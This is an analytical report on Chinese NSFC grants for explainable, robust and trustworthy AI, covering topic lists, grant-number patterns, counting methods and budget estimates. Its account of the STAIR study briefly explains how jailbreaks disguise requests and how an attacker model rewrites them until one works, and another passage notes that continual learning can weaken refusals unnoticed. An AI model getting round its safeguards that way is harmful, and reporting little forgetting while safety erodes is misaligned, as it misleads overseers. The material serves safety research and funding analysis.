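The special calls had one round each, whereas the NSFC offers its standing grants every year. Major projects are among the larger standing grants in information science. They last five years and can receive up to 15 million yuan each. From 2022 to 2025, the information sciences department published 36 topics for major projects, none of them mainly about explainable, robust or trustworthy AI.

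| Year | Topics | Planned grants | Topics under the AI code, F06 | Nearest match to trustworthy AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8 | 7 | 1 | Explainable answers, in a topic on teaching |
| 2023 | 8 | 6 | 0 | Learning from human feedback, in a topic on city planning |
| 2024 | 10 | 6 | 2 | Reliable continual learning, in a topic on deep learning frameworks |
| 2025 | 10 | 6 | 0 | Reasoning that obeys physics, in a topic on spatial intelligence |

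Most of the other topics concern communications, chips, space or heavy industry. The NSFC's 2025 list includes memory chips, silicon carbide circuits and the recycling of electronic waste. The 2026 topics are not easy to find online.

A place on the list doesn't guarantee a grant, since there are always more topics than planned projects. A topic on mapping the Moon by radar appears in nearly the same words in both 2023 and 2024, presumably because no team won it in 2023.

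### Reliable continual learning

The topic closest to AI safety is about deep learning frameworks such as PyTorch. In its 2024 list, the NSFC says large models are hard to move between different makers' chips. The winning team must support at least five Chinese computing systems and test the result in at least three fields, such as aerospace, public administration or health. One of the topic's four strands covers "robust" training and the reliable continual learning of large models.

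"Robust" probably refers mainly to hardware here. Chips round numbers, so two chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get different totals. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. A chip that adds the two 4s first gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Over billions of additions, such differences can disrupt a training run, as can a chip that fails halfway through. A method that tolerates both problems would be robust in an engineer's sense, but adversarial examples could still fool the model it produces.

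Continual learning has more to do with safety. It means training a model on new material after it has learned other things, and the usual problem is that the model forgets what it learned before. If engineers teach a model to refuse to help with fraud, later training on medical texts can weaken those refusals, even if the texts are harmless.

One remedy is to penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for the earlier training:

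$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{*})^2$$

Here $L_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on the new material, $\theta_i^{*}$ is the old value of weight $i$, $F_i$ is its importance for the old tasks, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Take a weight with an old value of 0 and a new loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-1)^2$, so that the new material alone would move it to 1. The best compromise is

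$$\theta = \frac{1}{1+\lambda F}$$

If $\lambda F$ is 9, the weight moves only to 0.1, but if $\lambda F$ is 0.1, it moves most of the way, to 0.91.

Engineers have to estimate $F$ from examples of the old tasks. If those examples are all translations and sums, the method will treat the weights behind the refusals as unimportant and let them change. A team could then measure reliability on ordinary skills, report very little forgetting, and miss that its model had become less safe. The NSFC sets no target for reliability in this strand.

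The NSFC's rules for the 2024 round required an application for a major project to cover all the research content in the guideline, divided into at most five sub-projects. But the special call that November let applicants choose part of a research direction.

### Explanations, feedback and attacks

Only one of the 36 topics, a 2022 topic on AI for teaching, contains the Chinese word for "explainable". The NSFC wanted "explainable automatic answering" and questions of adjustable difficulty. The team was to try out its teaching platform on a large scale in primary school science.

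A tutoring program can easily show its working. If a snail crawls 12 centimetres in 4 minutes, the program writes 12 / 4 = 3 centimetres a minute. But a language model may write down correct steps that had no influence on its answer. Researchers can test for this by changing the 4 minutes in the written working to 6 and letting the model continue. If it still answers 3 instead of 2, the working did not influence the answer. The guideline does not specify what kind of explanation would be good enough.

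The same topic includes decoding brain activity, sensing classroom activity without implants, and adapting teaching in response. It has no strand on privacy, although the trials involve children.

The 2023 list has no topic under F06. In a topic on making groups of cities more resilient, the NSFC asked for reinforcement learning (training by reward) that combines several AI agents with human feedback. Preference training for chatbots also uses human feedback, but here the feedback is meant to improve plans for land and transport. The guideline does not address whose feedback to use when residents and planners disagree.

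Another 2022 topic concerns the *anquan* of electricity grids. The NSFC names both meanings, information *anquan* and physical *anquan*, because an attack on a grid's information systems can cause a physical accident. For example, falsified sensor readings might cause the control software to disconnect a healthy power line. Such an attack resembles an adversarial example, and some defences may work for both, but the topic covers grids rather than learned models.

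### Robots that learn on the job

The other two F06 topics are about robots. The 2022 topic covers groups of agents that compete in conditions they can't fully observe, with "red against blue" and chase-and-escape games as tests. The mathematics is similar to that of adversarial training, since each side looks for its best move against the other side's best reply, but the aim here is to beat another team of robots.

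The 2024 topic is about underwater robots that maintain equipment for monitoring oil spills, red tides and storm surges. The robots must detect objects with an average accuracy of at least 90%, complete more than 85% of their trips to a target and finish more than 90% of their tasks on arrival. If a job needs all three and they are independent, a robot can only just meet the targets and complete about

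$$0.90 \times 0.85 \times 0.90 \approx 69\%$$

of its jobs. The guideline has no target for what happens in the other 31%, such as whether the robot stops safely or breaks the equipment.

These robots are also supposed to keep learning by trial and error after deployment. This makes sense because engineers cannot simulate murky water well, but it also means that a safety test done before launch no longer describes the robot once learning has changed its behavior. The NSFC requires self-learning to raise the success rate and efficiency of navigation by at least 10% over robots that do not learn this way, but it does not ask for repeated safety checks.

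A related 2024 topic, under the automation code F03, lists "trustworthy perception" among the problems that robots working in teams must solve. The phrase doesn't reappear in any of the topic's five strands.

The 2025 topic on spatial intelligence offers more for explainability. Its method, differentiable physics, puts a physical formula inside the model in a form that training can adjust. Suppose a robot pushes a box, which leaves its hand at 2 metres per second and slides to a stop. With gravity rounded to 10, the distance it slides is

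$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where $\mu$ is the friction between box and floor. If the model guesses that $\mu$ is 0.2, it predicts 1 metre. The box actually stops after 0.8 metres. At the model's guess, the slope of $d$ with respect to $\mu$ is −5, so training raises $\mu$ by 0.2 / 5 = 0.04. Another step or two brings it to about 0.25, which gives the right distance.

An engineer can check that number against the real floor, but can't do the same for most weights in an ordinary network. The NSFC wants errors below 10% for key physical quantities in at least 20 kinds of complex scene, including collisions and several kinds of fluid. It places the topic under computer science (F02), so a count of grants under the AI code alone would miss it.

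### How a topic gets on the list

Researchers suggest topics for major projects, and the department's expert committee votes on the best ones. According to the 科学网 copy of the call for 2027 topics, proposers must explain why the topic is urgent, what breakthrough they expect, how strong China's existing teams are, and how the project would relate to other NSFC grants and state programmes.

The last point could be awkward for a topic on trustworthy AI, because its proposers would have to explain what it adds to the explainable AI plan and the special calls. They would also have to argue for a single problem that one team could solve with up to five sub-projects. "Make AI trustworthy" is not such a problem, and a topic such as "detecting deception in language models" might fit better. No rule prevents a topic on trustworthy AI, and its absence may only mean that nobody has made a convincing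 proposal.

Topics compete within the department too. The office that handles AI also handles computer science and, judging by the telephone numbers in the guidelines, had eight of the 36 topics. In 2025 it had one. A topic on AI safety therefore probably has to compete with databases and computer networks before it competes with lasers.

The process is slow compared with the pace of AI development. The NSFC accepted suggestions for 2023 topics until 9 October 2022, about seven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to the NSFC's notice, it published the guidelines in July 2023 for projects running from January 2024 to December 2028. Unsurprisingly, the 2023 list doesn't mention large models, which first appear in the 2024 list. The deadline for 2027 topics was 21 September 2026. If the NSFC keeps the same schedule, those projects will run from January 2028 to December 2032.

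Besides suggestions, the NSFC draws on consultations with government departments and on its own workshops, the Shuangqing forums, where scientists try to narrow a field down to a few problems. The information sciences list had only 10 of the NSFC's 74 major project topics in 2024, and explainability can also come up in other departments. In 2023, the earth sciences department wanted an "explainable" computing engine for surveying and mapping.

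### Key projects and joint funds

Key projects are smaller than major projects. The department has some influence over their subjects, so a direction on robust learning under F06 would show that the department was interested in the topic as well as the applicant. It is unclear how many of the F06 directions from 2023 to 2026 concerned explainable, robust, secure or trustworthy learning. Even a count of these could miss relevant projects, because work on attacks and privacy can also go under computer science, which includes information security.

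The NSFC runs joint funds with partners who share the cost. Some take applications in the main March round, and others have their own guidelines. According to the second 2026 guideline for the NSFC's joint fund with companies, the fund aims to meet urgent industrial needs through basic research. The guideline's first topic, from the China National Petroleum Corporation, is controlling the structure and properties of plastics. The NSFC published another guideline on the same day for the Ye Qisun fund, which serves industrial technology. Its first topic is a way to stop aircraft control surfaces from fluttering.

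Joint funds could support trustworthy AI if a partner needed it. An oil company that lets a model run part of a refinery has good reason to want warnings before the model fails, but it would care less about whether the method works for chatbots. There is no readily available count of joint fund topics on explainable or robust AI, including topics in the funds with regions and government agencies.

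Researchers may apply for or hold only one project in each of these two funds. A researcher can submit an application without a free place under the NSFC's general limit, but the application counts toward that limit once the NSFC has formally received it. A professor who already has two grants can therefore apply to these funds more easily than for a key project.

### General and young scientist projects

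Applicants for general and young scientist projects choose their own topics, so the guidelines for these projects contain little about trustworthy AI. The annual guide describes each discipline's scope and the rules. A few general projects have earmarked topics, however, and Tongji University's guidance for applicants lists examples such as microgravity, high-altitude tunnels and the conservation of historic buildings.

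Under the NSFC's 2026 rules, a researcher in mainland China who has no employer, or whose employer is not a registered host, can apply only for a general project or a class C young scientist grant, and needs a host's agreement to do so. Their eligibility could matter for AI safety, because an engineer at an AI start-up may know more about how models go wrong than most professors do.

The absence of trustworthy AI from the guidelines does not indicate how much work is being done. Most research on adversarial examples or explanations could fit a general project, and the NSFC makes far more general awards than major ones. If the NSFC funds trustworthy AI steadily, it probably does so through general projects, though this is hard to prove.

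NSFC staff publish yearly reviews of applications and awards, but they sort the figures by discipline and class of grant. One review covers the whole information sciences department in 2023. Another covers computer science that year and also breaks down applications and awards by university. A third covers information acquisition and processing. Xie and colleagues' review of AI grants covers F06, but only its talent awards. None of these categories distinguishes projects on explaining a network from projects on making one faster.

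A success rate for trustworthy AI would be even harder to calculate, because it requires the number of applications as well as the number of awards, and outsiders normally see only the titles of funded projects. If robustness awards doubled in a year, outsiders normally couldn't tell whether reviewers had come to favor the subject or twice as many people had applied.

### Counting titles

The obvious way to find these grants is to search the titles of funded projects for words such as "explainable" and "robust". The 36 major project topics are a good test of this method because their full descriptions are public, so anyone can check what the titles omit.

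| Word | Topics with it in the title | Topics with it anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Explainable (可解释) | 0 | 1 |
| Robust (鲁棒) | 0 | 5 |
| Trustworthy (可信) | 0 | 3 |
| Adversarial (对抗) | 1 | 1 |
| Alignment (对齐) | 0 | 0 |

The only matching title is "Theory, methods and applications of adversarial games among multiple agents in open environments". This topic concerns competing robots, but a search would count it as research on adversarial examples. The Chinese word for "adversarial" also occurs in "generative adversarial network", a technique for producing images, so there could be many false hits among general projects.

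A title search for the five words would miss "Deep learning frameworks for complex heterogeneous computing systems and validation with large models", which includes a strand on reliable continual learning. It would also miss the earth sciences topic "Theory and methods of hybrid computing for intelligent surveying and mapping", whose explainable engine appears only in the description.

Adding *anquan* to the search would catch the grid topic, which has "active *anquan* control" in its title, but in a search of the whole NSFC it would also catch many projects on bridges, food and mines. Reading the full descriptions doesn't fully solve the problem either, because of the five topics that mention robustness, one is about satellite networks and another is about the settings for assembling aircraft and power equipment.

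A researcher can correct a title count by reading samples. Say a search of 5,200 AI project titles finds 200 hits. The researcher reads the summaries of 50 hits and finds that 30 are relevant, then reads 500 of the remaining 5,000 and finds 5 more. The estimate for the total is

$$200 \times \frac{30}{50} + 5{,}000 \times \frac{5}{500} = 120 + 50 = 170$$

The second term is uncertain because the sample contains only five relevant projects. The true number of missed projects could plausibly be anywhere from about 16 to 117. Narrowing that range requires reading many more summaries of projects that look irrelevant.

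After the NSFC put "explainable" in the name of a research plan, applicants had a reason to use the word in the titles of projects they would have proposed anyway. A rise in the number of grants with "explainable" in the title may therefore partly reflect a change in how applicants describe their work.

### Counting acknowledgements

Researchers normally acknowledge the NSFC in their papers and give the grant number, so another method is to collect papers on a theme and trace them back to grants. This shows what researchers did with the money. For example, a professor with a general project on image recognition may end up publishing on backdoors, which a search of grant titles would miss.

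Papers often acknowledge several grants, and readers can't tell which one paid for the work. If a paper on adversarial examples names four, a researcher can credit each with the whole paper, which inflates the total, or with a quarter of it, which avoids overcounting but is arbitrary. Counting papers rather than grants also makes a large group that publishes thirty papers from one grant look more important than a small group that publishes two.

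Choosing papers raises the same problem as choosing titles. Bai and colleagues' NSFC-funded study of loss spikes, for example, has none of the usual words in its title. It belongs in a count of explainable AI only if "explainable" covers deep learning as a technique, and not just the decisions of a particular model.

Acknowledgements also appear years after the grants are awarded. Many papers from the 2026 round of general projects, for example, will probably be published in 2029 or 2030. Titles are therefore the better source for recent years, despite their faults.

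## The university groups that win the grants

Acknowledgements in papers confirm that the NSFC has funded work on explaining or securing AI at Shanghai Jiao Tong, Tsinghua, Zhejiang and Beijing Jiaotong universities and at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They do not firmly connect any of these groups to the explainable AI plan or the 2024 special calls. A laboratory can be funded through general projects for years without winning a call that specifies explainability or safety, so a paper that credits the NSFC is weak evidence that its laboratory won a particular call. Grant numbers can sometimes narrow down which call funded the work.

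### How to read a grant number

An NSFC grant number usually has eight characters. The first identifies a department or a type of programme: 6 is the information sciences department, 9 is a major research plan and U is a joint fund. The next two digits are the year of the application round. In the information sciences department, the fourth digit identifies the class of grant, and the fifth usually matches the discipline code, so a 6 there means AI (F06) and a 2 means computer science (F02).

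| Grant number | Probable meaning |
|---|---|
| 62276199 | General project, 2022, AI |
| 62006177 | Young scientist grant, 2020, AI |
| 61836009 | Key project, 2018, AI |
| 91838303 | Major research plan, 2018 |
| U22B2054 | Joint fund, 2022 |

These five numbers come from the acknowledgements in *Delving into Semantic Scale Imbalance* (2022), a study of why image classifiers favour some categories over others. The researchers label some of the grants, which helps check the pattern. They list three numbers beginning with 9 under "Major Research Plan" and 61836009 under the key projects, but they also mention a separate programme for research groups beside 61836009.

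Grants from the explainable AI plan may also be recognizable by their numbers. Two of the three research plan numbers in the list begin with 91438 and the other with 91838. If the digits 38 identify the plan, all three grants come from the same plan, two from its 2014 round and one from its 2018 round. Numbers beginning with 92270, 92370, 92470 and 92570 would likewise come from the 2022 to 2025 rounds of a plan with the code 70. The explainable AI plan had a round in each of those years, so 70 may be its code. If so, its 2026 grants would begin with 92670.

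This is a reasonable guess, but other research plans may have had calls in the same four years. An award list or a grant holder's web page that gives such a number together with the plan's name would settle it. Even then, the number would not identify the research direction, since a grant from the 2022 round could be for defences against backdoors or for solving differential equations.

The acknowledgements in the 2022 study also show how loosely researchers use grant numbers. They list 13 NSFC grants from seven years. A four-year grant from the 2014 round would have ended in 2018, long before the paper came out. Grant holders have to report results to the NSFC, so they have a reason to add their number to any paper even loosely related to their project. The number also doesn't show which author holds the grant, and the holder may be a senior colleague who did little of the work.

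### Explaining answers at Shanghai Jiao Tong

Shanghai Jiao Tong University has at least two groups working on explanation. One, the mathematicians who studied condensation and loss spikes, wants to explain how training works. The NSFC supported their study of loss spikes, and their subjects match the theory directions in the explainable AI plan very closely. The other group, around the computer scientist Quanshi Zhang, explains individual answers from trained models. The plan's first three rounds had no separate direction for that subject.

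In June 2026, Zhang's group released a study of whether language models from different developers reach the same answer for the same reasons. It is not clear whether the NSFC paid for it. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, split each prompt into a small number of words or phrases, hid every possible combination of them, and recorded how strongly the model still predicted a particular next word. Their measure is the logarithm of the odds, where $p$ is the probability of that word:

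$$v = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose the score is 0 when two words are both hidden, 0.2 when the model sees only the first, 0.1 when it sees only the second and 1.2 when it sees both. The two words together do more than the sum of their separate effects, and the difference is the "AND interaction" between them:

$$I = 1.2 - 0.2 - 0.1 + 0 = 0.9$$

In one of the study's real prompts, "strong" and "spatial" had an interaction of 0.87 in favour of the next word "variation". That multiplies the word's odds by about 2.4, so it would raise a 20% chance to 37%. "OR interactions" take effect when at least one of the words is visible. In another prompt, the OR interaction between "fly" and "airspace" lowered the score of "rules" by 0.53.

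A prompt with 10 phrases has 1,024 combinations, and one with 20 has more than a million, so the method suits short prompts or long ones cut into a few large pieces. Using one interaction for every combination would reproduce the model's scores exactly, but the explanation would be as complicated as the model's behaviour. Normally, 50 to 150 interactions per prompt are enough to match the scores closely.

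Lou and colleagues extracted these interactions from 15 open models, including several versions of Qwen and Llama, using financial texts and general English. They counted an interaction as shared if it appeared in both models they were comparing and pushed the prediction in the same direction. More advanced models shared more interactions. The shared ones tended to involve fewer words and accounted for most of the predicted word's score.

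The interactions that only one model used were often numerous but largely cancelled each other out. The researchers measured this by dividing the net effect of a set of interactions by the sum of their sizes:

$$\rho = \frac{\left|\sum I\right|}{\sum |I|}$$

For example, interactions of 2, 1 and −0.5 have a net effect of 2.5 and a total size of 3.5, so $\rho$ is 71%. Interactions of 2, −1.9, 0.5 and −0.4 have a net effect of 0.2 and a total size of 4.8, so $\rho$ is 4%. When interactions mostly cancel out, as in the second example, Lou and colleagues regard them as something like noise. They also suggest that advanced models are converging on common patterns of inference.

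An auditor could use this to find strong interactions that only one model has, which may be worth checking. But agreement between models is poor evidence that they are right. Models trained on much the same internet text can learn the same prejudice, and a comparison would then count it as reliable. Effects that cancel out aren't always noise, since a model that weighs good evidence for and against a diagnosis should have large effects in both directions. The definition of "shared" is also broad, and an effect of 0.9 in one model and 0.1 in the other would count.

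The study fits the everyday sense of explainability better than the mathematicians' work does. An engineer can name the phrases that led to a particular answer, which is roughly what a refused loan applicant would want to know, but wouldn't know how the network computes the interaction between those phrases.

### Safer reasoning at Tsinghua

The NSFC supported the 2020 paper in which Zhang Bo, Zhu Jun and Su Hang of Tsinghua called for a third generation of AI. Zhu is also a senior author of a 2025 study on alignment. Its aims are close to those of the NSFC's January 2024 call for models that are both harmless and effective, but no NSFC grant is confirmed for the study.

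In *STAIR*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at Tsinghua tried to train models to think about the risk of a request before deciding whether to refuse it. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse by reflex, largely through the first few words of its answer. If an attacker disguises a request well enough to avoid triggering those words, which is called a jailbreak, the model may answer in full.

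The team first had GPT-4o rewrite answers to 20,000 questions as a series of reasoning steps followed by a final answer, and trained a smaller model on them. This taught the smaller model the format. The model then generated several possible next steps for each new question, continued them to a final answer, and graded the answers itself for helpfulness ($H$) and safety ($S$), both from −1 to 1. The team combined the two grades in a single reward:

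$$R = S \cdot H + 2S = S(H+2)$$

Since $H + 2$ is always between 1 and 3, the reward has the same sign as $S$. A safe answer therefore earns a higher reward than an unsafe one, however helpful the unsafe one is. Some made-up grades show how this works.

| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and useful | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Safe refusal that offers little else | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
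| Harmful but useless | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Harmful and detailed | −1 | 1 | −3 |

Helpfulness counts in favour of a safe answer and against an unsafe one, because a working recipe for a poison is worse than one that fails.

The team used a computer to trace each reward back to the reasoning steps that led to it, which produced pairs of better and worse steps. It trained the model on those pairs with direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model, and repeated the whole process three times. The team tested its method on two small open models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and Qwen 2 with 7 billion. The table compares the method's results on Llama with those of ordinary preference training and of SACPO, an earlier method designed to balance safety and helpfulness.

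| Test | Original Llama | Ordinary preference training | SACPO | STAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score against jailbreaks (0 to 1) | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Highly toxic requests refused | 48% | 55% | 58% | 70% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on ordinary tasks | 26% | 15% | 20% | 39% |

Ordinary training made the model safer but much less useful, while STAIR made it safer and more useful. STAIR also made the model more robust in the older sense, raising its accuracy on deliberately altered text from 58% to 69%. Asking the original model to reason step by step did not improve its resistance to jailbreaks, so the improvement seems to come from the safety training.

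Repeating the process mattered too. When Zhang and colleagues used all the questions in a single round, the jailbreak score reached only 0.73. With three rounds and extra computing when answering, it reached 0.94, about the same as Claude 3.5, the best commercial model they tested.

The finished model still failed to refuse 30% of the toxic requests. It scored 0.88 on average across two attacks, but 0.79 against the more realistic one, in which another model keeps rewriting the request until something works. Self-grading is also a risk, because a model that fails to detect a harm will give its own harmful response a good safety grade, and three rounds of training could then reinforce the mistake.

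The study also shows how hard it is to credit research to one university. Its authors work at Tsinghua, Beihang University, the AI security company RealAI, Alibaba and the model developer Baichuan. Nearly half of the pool of 50,000 training examples came from PKU-SafeRLHF, Peking University's human preference dataset. If the NSFC funded any of this work, the choice of which group to credit would be subjective.

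### A safety test from Beijing

The clearest link between NSFC grants and language model safety is at Beijing Jiaotong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. *M3-SafetyBench*, by Yang, Cheng and colleagues, presents a set of safety tests for Chinese language models and credits three NSFC grants (62372451, 62372082 and 62192785).

The first two grants are probably general projects from 2023. The third is probably part of a major project from 2021, in which case its last digit would mark it as the fifth sub-project. All three numbers have the digit for computer science rather than AI. Both special calls on generative AI and governance came later, so neither funded these three grants. The money for this work came from the NSFC's standing grants, Beijing's science foundation, a talent programme, and a research fund backed by the payments company Ant Group. This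 is only one case, but it supports the idea that much of the NSFC's money for trustworthy AI goes through grants whose guidelines barely mention it.

The researchers object that most existing tests cover a single method of attack or a narrow range of tasks. Their own set of tests has two levels, "content safety" and "functional safety". Content safety normally concerns whether a model writes something harmful, and functional safety whether the system does its job properly. The tests cover general use and education, in formats including open-ended and multiple-choice questions.

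Education should have its own safety tests because the right answer depends on who is asking. A description of a violent chemical reaction may be fine for a university laboratory but not for a class of ten-year-olds. A general safety test would probably apply the same standard to both.

The mixture of formats is useful because a model can recognise a safe answer without giving one. It may pick "tell an adult" from a list of four options and still write out dangerous instructions when a user asks an open question. Multiple choice scores are also flattering, because random guessing gets a quarter of the answers right. If a model scores 70%, and it guesses whenever it doesn't know, it knows the answer to only

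$$\frac{0.70 - 0.25}{0.75} = 60\%$$

of the questions. Open answers avoid this problem but need a judge, which makes its own mistakes.

One of the authors' affiliations is a Beijing municipal laboratory for the *anquan* of "multimodal superintelligence". The term "superintelligence" doesn't appear in the NSFC's calls on trustworthy AI, so at least some of the people it supports are thinking about more distant risks than those in its guidelines. Yang and colleagues tested something much closer to everyday use.

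### Zhejiang, Beihang and Hefei

Ji Shouling's laboratory at Zhejiang University studies attacks on AI systems. A recent paper from the laboratory on threats to language models covers backdoors, poisoned data and leaks of private information, nearly the same subjects as the explainable AI plan's old security direction. Ji and his co-authors credited two grants from the NSFC's joint funds, apparently from 2024, and a project from the separate national research programme. One of the two NSFC grant numbers seems to be misprinted, so a database search for the correct number could easily miss the paper.

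The joint funds gave the laboratory another source of NSFC money when the explainable AI plan dropped its security direction in 2025.

The evidence for Beihang University and the University of Science and Technology of China, in Hefei, is weaker. Researchers from both co-wrote a June 2025 survey of the safety of models that handle pictures and text (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2025). Its 11 authors come from eight institutions, including Sun Yat-sen University and Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. The survey shows that these groups are active in the field and know one another, but not which of them hold NSFC grants.

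### The featured result of April 2025

The NSFC's information sciences department listed a headline dated 14 April 2025, about progress in the *anquan* (safety or security) of large language models, among its funded results, so the agency had presumably supported the work. The headline doesn't include a researcher, university or grant number.

The work may have come from one of the one-year grants in the January 2024 call on generative AI, which had ended about six weeks earlier. But it could also have come from a general project or joint fund, since those produce results all year round.

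The announcement could refer to the Tsinghua study of safer reasoning, which came out in February 2025, or to results from many other laboratories, and nothing in the headline favours Tsinghua. It shows only that by early 2025 the department had funded some work on language models that it considered worth advertising.

### How concentrated the awards are

Measuring how concentrated the awards are would require a list of every project in the explainable AI plan, with its leader, university and amount. The department publishes some winners. In December 2024, it posted the results of that year's original exploration projects. A handful of papers cannot replace a full list for the plan, because famous groups publish more and are easier to find, which makes the awards look more concentrated than they are.

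The plan's design limits how widely the awards can spread. The 2026 round has room for about five key support projects and four integration projects, so at most about nine institutions can lead one. Most institutions that apply for NSFC grants do no serious AI research, but only a small minority of those that do could win.

The money is more concentrated than the grants are. Under the NSFC terms that Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics passed on in 2024, an integration project gets about four times as much as a key support project and at least 15 times as much as a cultivation project. If those amounts still apply in 2026, that year's four integration teams would get about three-quarters of the round's money. Each team may include several universities, though, so the lead university may not keep all of it.

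The entry requirements favour applicants who have already done well. In its 2026 guideline, the NSFC asks applicants for key support projects to have good earlier results and existing links with industry or users. In 2024, it wanted even the small cultivation projects to have a fairly good research base, as well as to be exploratory and original.

Requirements like these can turn luck into a lasting advantage, a pattern the sociologist Robert Merton called the Matthew effect. For example, two equally good groups might each start with a 20% chance of winning a grant in any round. Suppose only one wins in the first round, and the results from that grant raise its chance to 30% in later rounds. Its chance of winning nothing in the next five rounds is then 17%, compared with 33% for the other group. A reviewer who later compared their records would probably conclude that the group that won first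 was better.

### The steering group

The plan's steering group proposes the research directions, so it would matter if its members or their close colleagues also won the grants. There is no good evidence either way without a membership list for each year and an award list to compare it with.

Even with both lists, it would be easy to draw the wrong conclusion. The NSFC naturally picks experts from universities that are strong in the field, and those universities also win many grants. Suppose 20 equally successful universities share 80% of the plan's grants, and eight of them each have a member in the steering group. If membership made no difference at all, those eight would still win

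$$\frac{8}{20} \times 80\% = 32\%$$

of the grants. A critic who found that a third of the awards went to members' universities would have found nothing unusual.

A better test would compare a university's success before and after one of its professors joined. It would also help to check whether the wording of a direction closely matches a member's recent papers. For example, the plan's coverage of training dynamics fits the work at Shanghai Jiao Tong very well, but researchers in many other countries also study training dynamics. Experts often already work on the questions they think are important, so a match would justify looking further but would not prove favouritism.

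### One team, several schemes

Some teams draw on several NSFC schemes at once. The Beijing safety tests were funded by general projects and probably a major project. The 2022 study of image classifiers drew on general, key and young scientist grants, as well as joint funds and a research plan. In both cases, several authors probably brought their own grants.

It is harder to show that the same person collects several grants, because the acknowledgements don't match grants to people. The NSFC's limit of two grants for senior researchers should prevent the worst accumulation by individuals, despite its exemptions. But it does little to restrict laboratories. A laboratory with five professors can hold ten ordinary grants within the rules, and those professors may all work on the same models with the same students.

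### Whether to back established teams

One objection to concentrating grants in a few groups is that a professor's second large grant probably produces less than somebody else's first. The professor has no more hours than before and may just hire more people to work on similar ideas. Another objection is that the few funded groups may overlook the same problems. If most of the winners learned from the same few supervisors, they are likely to review one another's proposals and to find the same questions natural to ask. That would be especially bad for safety research, where much of the value comes from thinking of failures that nobody else has considered.

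The Tsinghua study has authors from two companies that develop language models, and the Beijing group had money from a fund backed by a third large technology company. There is no sign that these ties distorted the results. But if a country relied on a few such teams to test its models, it would have few testers with no connection to the developers.

The best argument for established teams is that some of the work is too big for anyone else. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token. For the 2025 project on separating memory from reasoning, with its minimum of 7 billion weights and a trillion tokens, that gives

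$$6 \times (7 \times 10^9) \times 10^{12} = 4.2 \times 10^{22}$$

operations. With 256 chips that each manage 150 trillion useful operations a second, one run takes about 13 days if nothing goes wrong, and a research team needs many runs. A young professor with eight chips would need more than a year for the first one.

Experienced teams also have the engineers to keep such a run going, and they can train students on equipment that most universities don't have. The NSFC makes a related case for its large team grants, which it considers an important way to turn leading researchers into scientists who can set the direction of a field. In 2025 it created a separate track for teams under 40 within one of these schemes. This gives younger teams a better chance, since they no longer compete directly with people who have 20 more years of publications.

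The argument from scale applies much more to some kinds of safety research than to others. The Shanghai study of shared interactions used models that others had already trained, and the Tsinghua team got good results by retraining small ones. A new jailbreak or a better test for deception may need only one clever student and a modest computing budget. For this kind of work, 15 small grants would probably lead to more discoveries than one large grant, but the explainable AI plan stopped offering small grants in 2026.

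## How much money goes to explainable, robust and trustworthy AI

Between 2022 and 2026, the NSFC planned about 218 to 258 million yuan in grants under the explainable AI plan and the two 2024 special calls. That is $32 million to $38 million at 6.8 yuan to the dollar, the exchange rate implied by CGTN's *China boosts 2026 science funding, focusing on basic research* (2026). Probably only about a twelfth of the money was for security and alignment.

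These sums cover direct costs but not overheads. If overheads came to 30% of direct costs, for example, the total would be 283 to 335 million yuan.

### Planned spending by call

The table multiplies the planned number of grants by their planned size. It starts in 2022, so it leaves out the six projects from the 2020 call.

| Call | Arithmetic (million yuan) | Planned direct costs (million yuan) |
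|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI plan, 2022 | (20–25 × 0.8) + (6–8 × 3) | 34–44 |
| Explainable AI plan, 2023 | (25–30 × 0.8) + (6–8 × 3) | 38–48 |
| Explainable AI plan, 2024 | (25 × up to 0.8) + (6 × 3) | Up to 38 |
| Explainable AI plan, 2025 | (15 × 0.4) + (6 × 3) + (3 × 8–12) | 48–60 |
| Explainable AI plan, 2026 | (5 × 2) + (4 × 3–5) | 22–30 |
| *All five rounds of the plan* | | *About 180–220* |
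| Generative AI, January 2024 | 6 × 0.5 | 3 |
| Data science and frontier AI, November 2024 | Total set by the NSFC | 35 |
| **All calls** | | **About 218–258** |

Any later special call on AI safety would add to the total.

The NSFC's interdisciplinary department wants to give each new research plan starting in 2028 a budget of 200 million yuan, which is in the middle of the estimated range for the explainable AI plan. If the explainable AI plan has a similar budget, the NSFC has already committed nearly all of it, which would be another reason not to expect a 2027 round.

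The NSFC has shifted money from small grants to large ones. Cultivation projects made up nearly half of the planned funding in the 2022 round. For 2025, the NSFC halved the size of each cultivation grant and planned only about 15 of them, so their share fell to 10% to 13%. In the 2026 round they get nothing, and the four integration projects get 55% to 67% of the funding. The integration projects' share would have been about three-quarters at 2025 grant sizes, but the NSFC cut each grant from 8 to 12 million yuan to 3 to 5 million.

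For the data science call, the NSFC planned 10 to 15 grants averaging 2 to 3 million yuan. Spending the full 35 million yuan at an average of no more than 3 million takes at least 12 grants. The call has 12 directions, so the NSFC may have intended one grant of about 2.9 million yuan for each.

### The share for security and alignment

The NSFC doesn't set a budget for each direction. The next table is based on an even split of the money for each size of grant across the directions on offer. No award list is available to check this assumption.

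| Directions | Assumed share | Estimate (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Security, 2022 cultivation projects | 1/6 of 16–20 | 2.7–3.3 |
| Privacy, 2022 key support projects | 1/6 of 18–24 | 3–4 |
| Privacy and attacks, 2023 cultivation projects | 1/10 of 20–24 | 2.0–2.4 |
| Security, 2024 cultivation projects | 1/11 of up to 20 | Up to 1.8 |
| Alignment, generative AI call | 1/6 of 3 | 0.5 |
| Governance and safety, data science call | 3/12 of 35 | 8.75 |
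| **Total** | | **About 19–21** |

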